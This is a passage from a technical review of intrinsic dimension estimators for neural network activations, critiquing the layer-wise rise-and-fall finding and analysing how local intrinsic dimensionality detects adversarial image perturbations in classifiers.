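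where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant here. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 it reduces to d/μ^(d+1), the Pareto law behind TwoNN. There is no general formula for the best d, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the curves for different dimensions overlap less as n₁ grows, which makes the dimensions easier to tell apart.

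Denti and colleagues tested GRIDE on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise in all three coordinates. The spiral has one dimension, but TwoNN estimated 2.99. GRIDE estimated 2.70 using the 100th and 200th nearest neighbours, 1.56 using the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 using the 750th and 1,500th.

One can instead keep TwoNN and discard most of the points, which moves the remaining neighbours farther apart. With one point in a thousand left, TwoNN gave 1.71, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE's interval at its largest setting was 0.996 to 0.998. This surely understates the real uncertainty, because the calculation treats the ratios as independent even though neighbourhoods of 1,500 points in a set of 5,000 overlap heavily. The interval for neighbours 100 and 200 was also narrow, at 2.69 to 2.71, and the true value was far outside it.

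Trying different distances with GRIDE takes little computation, but someone still has to decide which distance is relevant. The true dimension was known in the spiral example, but it isn't for activations, so the usual advice is to look for a plateau, a range of n₁ over which the estimate hardly changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does this separately for every model and training checkpoint.

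### Linear measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. The simplest linear estimate of dimension is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the total variance.

The estimated dimension depends on the share of variance that the components must explain. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. The first component explains 67% of the variance and the first two explain 83%, so a threshold of 60% gives one dimension, 80% gives two, and 90% gives three. Levina and Bickel consider eigenvalues useful for exploring data, where a plot may show a clear drop, but not for estimating dimension reliably.

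The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i are the eigenvalues. For 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is m. Weak directions count for little, even when there are many of them. A cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 varies in 101 directions, but its participation ratio is only about 4.

Linear and neighbour-based measures give different results for curved data. For points spread evenly along a straight line in a plane, the participation ratio is 1, and so is the LID of any point that isn't near an end. Bending the line into a half circle raises the participation ratio to 1.37, and closing it into a full circle raises it to 2, because the points then vary equally in both directions of the plane.

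LID hardly changes as long as the neighbours are close. On a circle of radius 1, the share of points within straight-line distance r of a given point is (2/π) · arcsin(r/2). Putting this into the definition gives

LID(r) = (r/2) / [ √(1 − r²/4) · arcsin(r/2) ]

which is 1.001 at a distance of 0.1, 1.10 at a distance of 1 and 2.4 at a distance of 1.9. A short piece of the circle is almost straight, so nearby neighbours give the right answer. Neighbours from the far side bring the curvature back in.

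The Swiss roll shows the same thing in three dimensions. In tests by Amsaleg and colleagues with 10,000 points, PCA gave 3 and the maximum-likelihood estimate gave 1.96. With only 1,000 points, the neighbours were farther apart, and the maximum-likelihood estimate rose to 2.49.

LID can also be much higher than the participation ratio. In the cloud with one strong direction and a hundred weak ones, LID at very short distances is 101 if the points follow a normal distribution, while the participation ratio is about 4. An attack could easily change one measure without changing the other.

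### Choices in making a measurement

Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer, so they didn't have to guess where a difference would appear. Measuring only a late layer takes less computation and stays close to the network's decision, but may miss a difference in earlier layers. In a language model, researchers usually measure the vector that each token carries from one layer to the next. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, record this vector after each layer has updated it. Comparing two groups of inputs at the same layer is safer than comparing different layers, because Schulte and Rügamer dispute that estimates track the true dimension from layer to layer.

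A convolutional layer with 64 filters on a 32 by 32 grid outputs 65,536 numbers per image. Researchers can keep them all or average each filter's output over the grid (average pooling), which leaves 64. Pooling makes distances faster to compute and less sensitive to where an object is in the image. It also limits the intrinsic dimension to at most 64 and may average away a perturbation that affects only a few positions.

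Estimating intrinsic dimension in a language model requires choosing which tokens to include. Schulte and Rügamer used the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, because its activation can depend on all the tokens before it. Viswanathan and colleagues used every token of a single prompt. This allows a separate estimate for each prompt but requires long prompts. They recommend at least about 500 tokens and used 1,024.

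Most researchers use Euclidean distance, though the definition of LID allows others. The choice doesn't always matter much. When Facco and colleagues applied TwoNN to a simulation of an RNA molecule with two quite different distances, they estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 9.5 and 8.5.

Squaring every distance halves the maximum-likelihood estimate of LID, because it doubles every logarithm in the formula. This can easily happen by accident with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine distance equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so it gives exactly half the LID that Euclidean distance gives on the same vectors. Both figures are valid, but they shouldn't appear side by side without an explanation.

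**Reference sample.** The point under study must not be in its own reference sample, because its distance to itself is zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Exact duplicates of the point cause the same problem. A larger sample gives closer neighbours, but a small random batch takes less computation. Ma and colleagues found batches of 100 with k = 20 sufficient to separate adversarial from other examples. Twenty neighbours are a fifth of such a batch but only 0.04% of a set of 50,000, so the two set-ups measure LID at very different distances.

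Researchers also have to decide whether to sample activations from all classes or only one. Activations from a single class are more likely to form one coherent cloud, but Ma and colleagues expect an adversarial example's neighbours to come from several classes' manifolds, which a single-class sample would hide.

**Number of neighbours.** Using more neighbours reduces random error but also takes in regions where the density or dimension may differ. Levina and Bickel averaged their estimates over k = 10 to 20 neighbours. In their simulations, the estimates were too high for the smallest k, settled by about k = 10 and then slowly fell. Amsaleg and colleagues found that estimates took about 100 distances to stabilise.

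A hundred neighbours may be too many if the data form small clusters. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore also uses the distances between neighbours. Twenty neighbours provide only 20 distances from the central point, but 190 among themselves. Adding these directly to the formula would make the estimate too low, because a neighbour near the edge has close neighbours outside the region that would be left out. The method corrects for this by measuring from a centre that moves gradually from each neighbour towards the original point as the ball expands. It assumes that the dimension is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Its estimates varied much less at small k, with about the same bias.

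Another option is to let k vary from point to point. Di Noia and colleagues describe an adaptive version of GRIDE that uses larger neighbourhoods where the density permits. For GRIDE with a fixed setting, Viswanathan and colleagues compared values of n₂ from 2 to 256 on one prompt and chose 4. Schulte and Rügamer averaged over six settings, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64.

Halving the distance to the nearest neighbours in m dimensions takes 2^m times as many points, which is about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Collecting more data therefore soon stops helping, and high estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to be too low. Linear measures also have a hard limit, because a cloud of N points spans at most N − 1 directions. The participation ratio of 100 activations can't exceed 99, even in a layer with 4,096 units.

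Adding data points can push a TwoNN estimate above the dimension a researcher wants to measure, because neighbours become so close that noise dominates the distances between them. Facco and colleagues showed this with a flat two-dimensional sheet to which they added slight noise in 20 directions. TwoNN gave 2 with around 1,000 points, but the estimate rose as they added more. They recommend taking random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a plateau in the estimate. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, they found a plateau at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images, and the full set gave a higher estimate.

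The estimated dimension changes with the number of points, so a difference between two groups is meaningful only if their samples are the same size. Viswanathan and colleagues cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens for this reason. Comparisons of adversarial and natural activations should likewise use reference samples of equal size.

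## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

An estimator of intrinsic dimension returns a number for almost any set of distances, even when its assumptions fail. In the best-known result about activations, the estimated dimension rises through a network's early layers and falls through the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer have since proved that the true dimension cannot rise in this way.

### The rise and fall across layers

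Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of seven large categories, estimated the dimension of each category's activations and averaged the results. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the average rose to a peak of 100 to 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to around ten at the output. The rise was weaker in AlexNet.

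They studied the last hidden layer with a larger set of about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images. The correlation between estimated dimension and error rate was 0.94 across all networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

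A sample of two thousand images has only about two per ImageNet category. If a network separates the categories well, an image may have one close neighbour from its own category and a second neighbour much farther away, which would lower a TwoNN estimate regardless of the true dimension. In VGG-16, however, the estimate hardly changed with the number of images, which counts against this explanation.

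Training affects the pattern. An untrained VGG-16 had nearly the same estimate at every layer. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate grew in the second half of the network instead of falling.

The estimated dimension does not rise and then fall across the layers of every network. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports a minimum in the middle of Image GPT, which generates images. But the rise and fall also appears in recent image models, and researchers still interpret it as a change in dimension. In *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it in DINOv2 and CLIP and took it as a sign that the middle layers contain more diverse features. Their detector doesn't depend on this interpretation,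 because they chose its layer by testing every layer on training images.

### High dimensions come out too low

Ansuini and colleagues warned that their estimates above about 20 were only lower bounds. Later tests show that the problem is widespread. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*) tested eight estimators on 1,000 points drawn from spheres of 2 to 20 dimensions. Five of them, including TwoNN and maximum likelihood, underestimated the dimension by more as it rose. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*) found that most estimators do well on low-dimensional data but struggle above about six dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer tested much higher dimensions, using 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. The underestimates grew drastically, and changing the number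 of neighbours did not remove them.

One cause is that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 50 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. As a neighbourhood around a point near the surface expands, it soon reaches past the edge of the data, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the neighbourhood's volume.

The other cause is that even the nearest neighbours are far away. Seen from the centre of a ball with many dimensions d, two random points are almost at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Among 5,000 points, the nearest neighbour is typically the one whose cosine is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. Working out LID at that distance gives a rough prediction of the estimate:

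| True dimension | Approximate estimate from 5,000 points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 55 |
| 200 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 215 |
| 4,000 | 455 |

A true dimension 40 times as high raises the estimate only about eightfold.

The error depends on the shape of the data, so a table like the one above may not correct it reliably. Binnie and colleagues compared a six-dimensional sphere with the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, which also has six dimensions. They used 2,500 points from each. As the number of neighbours grew, the maximum-likelihood estimate settled below six for the sphere and above six for the rotations, so a correction based on spheres would have made the estimate for the rotations worse.

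### Why the true dimension cannot rise

If the bias were the same at every layer, the rise and fall could still be real. Schulte and Rügamer rule this out with a short argument about how much a layer can stretch distances.

A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling, the usual normalisation steps and the replacement of negative values with zero all satisfy this condition. So does any chain of them, which covers most image classifiers.

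The proof uses the pointwise dimension

d(x) = lim ln F(r) / ln r, as r goes to zero

where F(r) is again the share of data within distance r of x. It equals the theoretical LID whenever that limit exists, and TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum-likelihood estimator all target it. The lemma states that for almost every x, the pointwise dimension of the outputs at f(x) is no higher than that of the inputs at x.

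To see why, suppose the share of inputs within a small distance ρ of x is about c·ρ^m. All of these inputs end up within Lρ of f(x). With r = Lρ, the share of outputs within r of f(x) is therefore at least c·(r/L)^m. If the outputs had a dimension n greater than m, this share would shrink like r^n and fall below that bound once r was small enough. So the output dimension cannot exceed m. It can be lower, because other inputs may also end up near f(x).

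Applying the lemma layer by layer shows that the true dimension can only stay the same or fall, which conflicts with the estimated rise. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) had already called a rise impossible for smooth manifolds. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) points out that the estimated rise also conflicts with a theorem that the rank of a network's features cannot grow with depth.

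Natural images may lie on several separate manifolds, perhaps one per class. This would not reconcile the rise in the estimates with the lemma, because the lemma concerns the neighbourhood of a single point and so holds on each manifold. Schulte and Rügamer plotted the ResNet-34 estimates class by class and found that the estimates rose within each class too. This check adds little evidence, because the original curves already averaged separate estimates for each class.

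In language models, self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz over any bounded set of inputs, but not over unlimited inputs. When Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts and countably many activations, and a countable set has dimension zero. There are also only finitely many possible digital images of a given size and bit depth, but Schulte and Rügamer treat this as a limit of digital storage, because the light a camera records varies continuously.

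### What the estimates measure instead

The lemma concerns distances that shrink to zero, but an estimate uses neighbours at a finite distance. If 1,000 points are spread over a strip 10,000 units long and one unit wide, neighbours are typically several units apart, so the strip looks like a line and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer then divides the long coordinate by 10,000, the points fill a unit square and TwoNN gives about 2, although the true dimension is two in both cases. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* uses a stretched manifold of this kind to explain how a false rise in estimated dimension can appear.

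Ansuini and colleagues produced the effect in a real network. They chose a random amount of brightness for each MNIST image and added it to every pixel. This gave the data one more way to vary, but the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3 because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy. Its estimates rose in the early layers and then fell, whereas the original digits had produced no early rise. The first layers probably remove differences in brightness, which don't help tell digits apart, so the estimates begin to reflect the other directions in which the images vary.

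Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. That is right for the limit in their lemma, but the limit may not be what matters in practice. Binnie and colleagues point out that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension, because a single curve can always pass through all its points. It does have a rate at which neighbours accumulate at a given distance, and this rate can really rise from one layer to the next, as it does for the strip. Calling this rate the dimension of the manifold is a mistake unless the distance is also stated.

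Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, and 1.1 is also the median ratio, TwoNN's quick formula gives a dimension of about 7. Adding 1 to both distances raises the result to about 14. Lifting a point off a sheet raises its LID through the same kind of change.

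They ruled out the number of units per layer as a cause, because it stays at 4,096 in these models, and the angle between activations, because its average hardly changes across layers. They consider the growing length of the activation vectors a likely cause, but length by itself can't explain the rise, because doubling every vector also doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In the convolutional networks they tested, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth.

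A better candidate is the way variance is spread over linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer measured this with the von Neumann entropy

S = − Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, S is ln m. The entropy followed the estimated dimension closely in the language models, and they found a strong connection in image networks too.

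An earlier result makes it less certain that TwoNN mainly reflects the spread of variance. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in VGG-16, and the count followed much the same course across layers before and after training. The TwoNN estimate was flat across layers before training but rose and then fell across them afterwards. If TwoNN mainly reflected the spread of variance, training should have changed both measures in similar ways. Schulte and Rügamer used pretrained networks, so comparing entropy with TwoNN in untrained ones would be a useful test.

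### What a biased estimate can still do

A detector can separate two groups even if its dimension estimates are wrong. If the true dimensions of two balls are 100 and 200, estimates of 55 and 85 are far too low but in the right order. A detector's AUC depends only on how often one group scores above the other, so any bias that preserves the order of the scores does not change the AUC.

The lemma also doesn't count against comparing adversarial and natural activations at the same layer, because it only relates the dimension at one layer to the dimension at an earlier one. It doesn't apply to the LID of an adversarial point among natural neighbours if no natural data lie arbitrarily close to that point.

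A reliable difference in estimates shows only that neighbours are arranged differently around the two groups. The sphere and the rotations got different estimates even though both have six dimensions. Before concluding that adversarial regions have more dimensions, researchers also have to rule out differences in density, shape, noise and distance from the reference sample.

The correlation between low estimates and accuracy also holds whatever TwoNN measures, but it has exceptions. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the estimate in the last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose, although the network did not overfit substantially.

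### Practical checks

An estimate can be checked by running the same code on synthetic data of known dimension, with the same number of points and coordinates as the activation data. The synthetic data should include several shapes and a range of dimensions around the measured value. The check fails if the estimates level off as the true dimension rises, or if the estimates for two shapes of equal dimension differ by as much as those for the groups under study.

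Simply placing a known shape in a larger space is too easy a test because it leaves all the distances unchanged. As the formulas predict, Ansuini and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in 100,000 dimensions, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found no effect when they varied the ambient dimension from 6 to 50. Bending the shape into the extra dimensions or adding noise makes the test harder.

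Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement, that estimates should not rise from one layer to the next. A stricter test could use rendered images of an object in which only five settings vary, such as its position, size and angle. If the images change smoothly with the settings, no layer's activations can have more than five dimensions, so an estimate of 15 would be too high by at least ten.

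Repeating the estimate on random subsets of the data shows whether it depends on sample size. Ansuini and colleagues reduced a set of 1,440 images in steps to 90 and found stable estimates across a wide range of sizes. The estimate failed this check for normally distributed points with the same covariances as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. It was about a hundred times higher than for the real activations and kept growing as they added points.

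It also helps to plot the estimate against the number of neighbours, k. For 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied k from 5 to 750. The maximum-likelihood estimate fell as k grew, while an estimate from local PCA rose, and both tended to stabilise for k between 20 and 50. If the curve never levels off, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of k.

An estimate can level off at a wrong value, so a plateau does not prove that it is accurate. Researchers also should not choose k because it gives the answer they expect. Binnie and colleagues found that local PCA seemed to get the right dimension every time, but mainly because they could tune it to known answers. When comparing adversarial and natural examples, it is safest to fix k beforehand or to show the full curve of estimates against k for both groups.

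One way to check an estimate is to add increasing amounts of random noise to the activations and estimate the dimension again. If a little noise raises the estimate sharply, noise already in the data may have inflated it. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) gives a good design for this test. It uses 24 shapes of known dimension and five noise levels, scaled to the size of a neighbourhood. The clean points stay the same at every level, so any change in accuracy comes from the noise.

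Noise that looks negligible in one unit can add up across a layer. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of D units separates two otherwise identical activations by about σ√(2D). With σ = 0.01 and 65,536 units, the separation is about 3.6, which could easily exceed the distance between real neighbours.

Groups should be compared at equal sample sizes because the estimate depends on the number of points. By the rough calculation used for the table, 500 points from a 1,000-dimensional ball would give an estimate of about 185, and 5,000 points would give about 215. Researchers should cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one and repeat the comparison with several random draws to see whether the gap remains. Comparing two random halves of the natural examples shows how large a gap chance alone can produce.

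When both groups draw their neighbours from the same natural reference sample, that sample should exclude the original of each adversarial image. Suppose an adversarial image has 20 neighbours and an estimated LID of 20. If its original replaces one of those neighbours, at a tenth of the distance to the farthest neighbour, the estimate drops to about 6.

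## Comparing adversarial with natural activations, layer by layer

The claim that adversarial activations have a higher intrinsic dimension than natural ones rests largely on one set of experiments. Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer of three image classifiers for natural images, adversarial images and images with random noise. LID was clearly higher for the adversarial images in the last layers. This may not mean that their activations have a higher dimension, since distance from the natural activations also raises LID.

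### The protocol

Ma and colleagues trained one convolutional network each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks correctly classified 99.3%, 84.6% and 92.2% of the test images. The team discarded the images that the networks got wrong, used 80% of the rest to develop detectors and kept 20% for testing. They then repeated these steps for one batch after another:

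1. Take a minibatch of 100 natural images.
2. Attack each image to get 100 adversarial images.
3. Add random noise to each natural image, as large as the adversarial perturbation of the same image.
4. Run all 300 images through the network and record their activations at every layer.
5. For each activation, find the k nearest activations of natural images from the minibatch at the same layer, using Euclidean distance.
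6. Turn the k distances into an LID estimate with the maximum-likelihood formula.

Each image gets one estimate per layer. The team counted every operation as a layer, including pooling, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and softmax (the final step, which turns logits into probabilities). The CIFAR-10 network therefore has 26 layers, including the input, and each image gets 26 estimates. A logistic regression then learns weights for these estimates to distinguish adversarial images from the other two groups.

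The team tried values of k from 10 up to nearly 100 and kept the one with the highest average AUC across all attacks, which was 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but it gives weaker support for a claim about dimension because they chose k to separate the groups, not to make the estimates accurate.

The published pseudocode also leaves the original of each altered image in the minibatch. This lowers the estimate more for a noisy image that stays close to its original than for an adversarial image that moves far away, so it could explain part of the gap between those two groups. It can't explain the gap between adversarial and natural images. The effect is probably small at the softmax layer, because the natural and noisy estimates there were almost the same.

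### What the random noise rules out

A detector trained only on natural and adversarial images might learn to recognise any alteration, and so flag a grainy photograph that the network classifies correctly. Adding noisy images to the non-adversarial group prevents this. It also helps explain why LID rises for adversarial images. If noise of the same size leaves LID unchanged, the rise must depend on the direction of the perturbation.

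For most attacks, Ma and colleagues used Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as the adversarial perturbation as a control. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) needed a different control because it changes a few influential pixels, two at a time, until the network makes a mistake. For JSMA, they set the same number of randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value.

The noise matches the attack in size only at the input. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.37, which is less than two steps out of 255 per colour value. Random noise this faint should barely affect a classifier, whereas the attacker has chosen a perturbation that changes the output. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured how far activations move at each layer after an attack and after a harmless transformation. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacks much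 more often made this movement grow beyond the harmless range, and a single step from one layer to the next often accounted for most of the growth.

By the last layers, an adversarial activation has therefore probably moved much farther than its noisy counterpart. The control shows that some pixel changes of this size do not raise LID, but it does not show whether any change to the activations as large as the attack's would raise it. A stricter control would increase the noise until it moved the activations at a given layer as far as the attack did.

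### The results of 2018

Ma and colleagues compared LID with two measures that other researchers were then using to detect attacks. Kernel density measures how crowded the data are around a point. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's prediction varies over repeated runs, here 50, with different units switched off at random. The table gives the AUC in per cent for LID and for a detector that combined the other two measures:

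| Dataset | Detector | Fast gradient | BIM, stops at first error | BIM, 50 steps | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Density and uncertainty | 82.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 90.1 | 95.4 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty | 70.4 | 81.3 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.4 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| SVHN | Density and uncertainty | 86.9 | 83.6 | 99.5 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
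| SVHN | LID | 97.6 | 87.6 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 97.6 |

LID did better in every case, but the margin varied a lot. On CIFAR-10 it was 12 percentage points for the fast gradient method and about one point for either version of BIM. LID's AUC also changed little with its setting, k, while kernel density needed very different bandwidths (the width of the region over which it counts neighbours) for different datasets.

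The size of the perturbation in pixel space does not predict how well LID detects an attack. On CIFAR-10, fast gradient perturbations were about seven times as long as Carlini–Wagner perturbations, yet LID's AUC was 82.38% on fast gradient attacks and 98.94% on Carlini–Wagner attacks. The version of BIM that stops at the first error made perturbations almost as short as Carlini–Wagner's, but LID's AUC on it was only 82.51%.

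Ma and colleagues also computed the AUC from one layer at a time to see where the difference arises. On CIFAR-10, LID did not separate the groups at the input or in the 17 convolution and pooling layers. It began to separate them in the dense layers, where every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, and separated them most strongly at the softmax layer. The team describes the difference as growing with depth, but there was hardly any difference in most of this network's layers.

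They plotted the estimates themselves only for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 100 images of each kind. The adversarial estimates were clearly higher than the others. But the plots rescale the estimates to run from 0 to 1, so they show the order of the groups but not how many dimensions separate them.

For the other attacks, the evidence that LID is higher is more indirect. Logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, so the AUC could be high even if LID fell at some layers. The direction of the difference matters, as results for Bayesian uncertainty show. A detector that used this measure and was trained on fast gradient examples had an AUC of 2.65% on BIM with 50 steps, which means it separated the groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The BIM examples lay so far past the decision boundary that the network was less uncertain about them than about natural images.

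LID did much better on the same test. A detector trained only on fast gradient examples reached AUCs of 82.3% and 91.6% on the two versions of BIM, 89.9% on JSMA and 93.3% on Carlini–Wagner. All but the first are higher than its 82.4% on the fast gradient method itself. Ma and colleagues concluded that the regions around different kinds of adversarial examples have similar dimensional properties. The transfer shows that the attacks change the estimates in a similar pattern, but one would also expect this if they all moved activations away from the natural ones.

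The team also reported that their detector withstood an attacker who knew about it, but *ViTGuard* (2024) notes that stronger attacks later defeated it.

### Neighbours from several manifolds

The estimates use only natural neighbours, so Ma and colleagues need a further argument to link these estimates to the dimension of the adversarial region. They argue that the neighbours of an adversarial example come from more than one manifold. Some belong to the manifold of the original image, because the perturbation is small. But if most did, the example would probably not have fooled the network. Together, the neighbours should therefore span more directions than any single manifold, which should raise the estimate.

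The team did not report the neighbours' classes, so this part of the explanation is untested. Natural images in this experiment also have neighbours from other classes. A batch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten of each, so a natural image shares its class with about nine others. With k = 20, more than half of its neighbours must come from other classes.

A second manifold does not necessarily raise LID either. If a point lies midway between two parallel flat sheets of data, both sheets have the same share of the data within any distance r of it. Adding the second sheet therefore doubles both F(r) and F′(r), which leaves LID, r · F′(r) / F(r), unchanged. The point has a higher LID than points on either sheet only because it lies at a distance from both.

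### LID and the size of the perturbation

Weerasinghe and colleagues tried to explain mathematically why LID detects adversarial examples. They consider a natural point a, its perturbed version b and another natural point c. Let x be the distance from a to c, y the distance from b to c, and δx the length of the perturbation, so that δ is the perturbation's length relative to x. Let F_b(r) be the share of data within distance r of b. If δx is less than y, their main theorem states that

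ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) − η)

for a small positive number η and a large enough dataset. Apart from η, this is the earlier formula that recovers a dimension from two radii and two volumes. The radii are the distances from b to a and to c, and shares of data take the place of volumes.

The theorem's bounds do not require a strong association between δ and LID, although Weerasinghe and colleagues take the theorem as support for one. Suppose the data fill an m-dimensional space evenly around b, so that F_b(r) is proportional to r^m. The ratio of logarithms is then m for every δ, because the perturbation has only moved the point to another part of the same data. The theorem also assumes data arbitrarily close to b, which excludes the case of most interest, a point lying off the natural data.

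A further theorem, about the direction of the perturbation, contains an error. When b moves away from c, the ratio y/(δx) is larger than 1/δ. The theorem replaces y/(δx) with 1/δ in the lower bound on LID(b), which raises the bound, and the raised bound need not hold. If b moves directly away from c by half the distance x, then y/(δx) is 3 and 1/δ is 2. For data spread evenly in ten dimensions, with η close to zero, the theorem's lower bound is 10 · ln 3 / ln 2, or 15.8, but the true LID is 10.

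The experiments are more useful than the theorems. The team took 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and perturbed them by increasing amounts δ in the direction of a gradient attack. They estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) among 1,000 or 5,000 images, using 100 or 1,000 neighbours, and used the neighbour halfway down each list as c. On both datasets, the estimated LID and both bounds rose with δ.

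δ went up to 2.5, so most of these perturbations were far larger than those of real attacks. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random images are typically about 20 apart in L2 norm. If c is 10 away, a Carlini–Wagner perturbation of 0.37 gives a δ of about 0.04, and the common limit of 8/255 per colour value gives at most 0.17. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that their bounds become numerically unstable when δ is close to zero. In pixel space, even successful attacks are tiny compared with the distances between images, although Weerasinghe and colleagues expected attacks to avoid this range because a perturbation has to be large enough to affect the network.

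The experiments also had no random noise for comparison. The team found that only 5.56% of the MNIST perturbations and 0.65% of the CIFAR-10 perturbations moved the image towards c, and took this as preliminary evidence that attacks push images away from natural data. Random perturbations would have produced much the same result, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line from a to c, so any step that is not very short almost always increases the distance to c. The rising estimates are good evidence that LID increases with displacement, but the experiments provide no evidence that the displacement has to be adversarial.

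### How much displacement alone can do

The earlier example of a point at height h above a flat sheet of data shows how large this effect can be. For a d-dimensional sheet, the LID at distance R can be written as

d / (1 − h²/R²)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is somewhat higher than this, because it averages over all neighbours out to R and the formula gives higher values at shorter distances. The last column of the table comes from integrating ln(R/r) over the neighbours. For a sheet with d = 10:

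| Height as a share of R | LID at R | Average estimate from many neighbours within R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 61 |

The table is only an illustration, since real activations do not lie evenly on a flat sheet, but displacement alone can produce a large rise in LID.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of ρ, the radius of the patch of sheet that contains the neighbours. Since ρ² = R² − h², the LID at R equals d(1 + h²/ρ²). A displacement of ρ doubles the LID, and a displacement of 2ρ multiplies it by five. The increase therefore depends on the size of the displacement relative to the usual distance between natural neighbours.

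This fits the pattern across layers. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of 0.37 would raise LID in pixel space by only about 0.5%, even if the neighbours lay within a patch of radius 5, and noise of the same size would raise it no more than that. Neither adversarial nor noisy images should therefore stand out in the early layers, which agrees with what Ma and colleagues found. In later layers, the network amplifies the adversarial displacement and probably also draws images of the same class closer together, so the displacement h grows while the patch radius ρ shrinks.

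*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that ordinary outliers, as well as adversarial examples, tend to have high LID. An adversarial activation could be just such an outlier.

None of this shows that adversarial regions have few dimensions. Adversarial activations could be displaced from the natural data and also differ from it in dimension. Comparing the LID of adversarial and noisy activations that are equally far from their nearest natural neighbours could separate the two effects. If the gap in LID disappeared, displacement would be enough to explain it. A remaining gap would be a stronger reason to look for a difference in the shape of the data around the two groups.

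### The softmax layer

LID separated the groups best at the softmax layer. For CIFAR-10, this layer outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, so the outputs can occupy at most nine dimensions. A confident network gives almost all the probability to one class, so the natural images form ten tight clusters.

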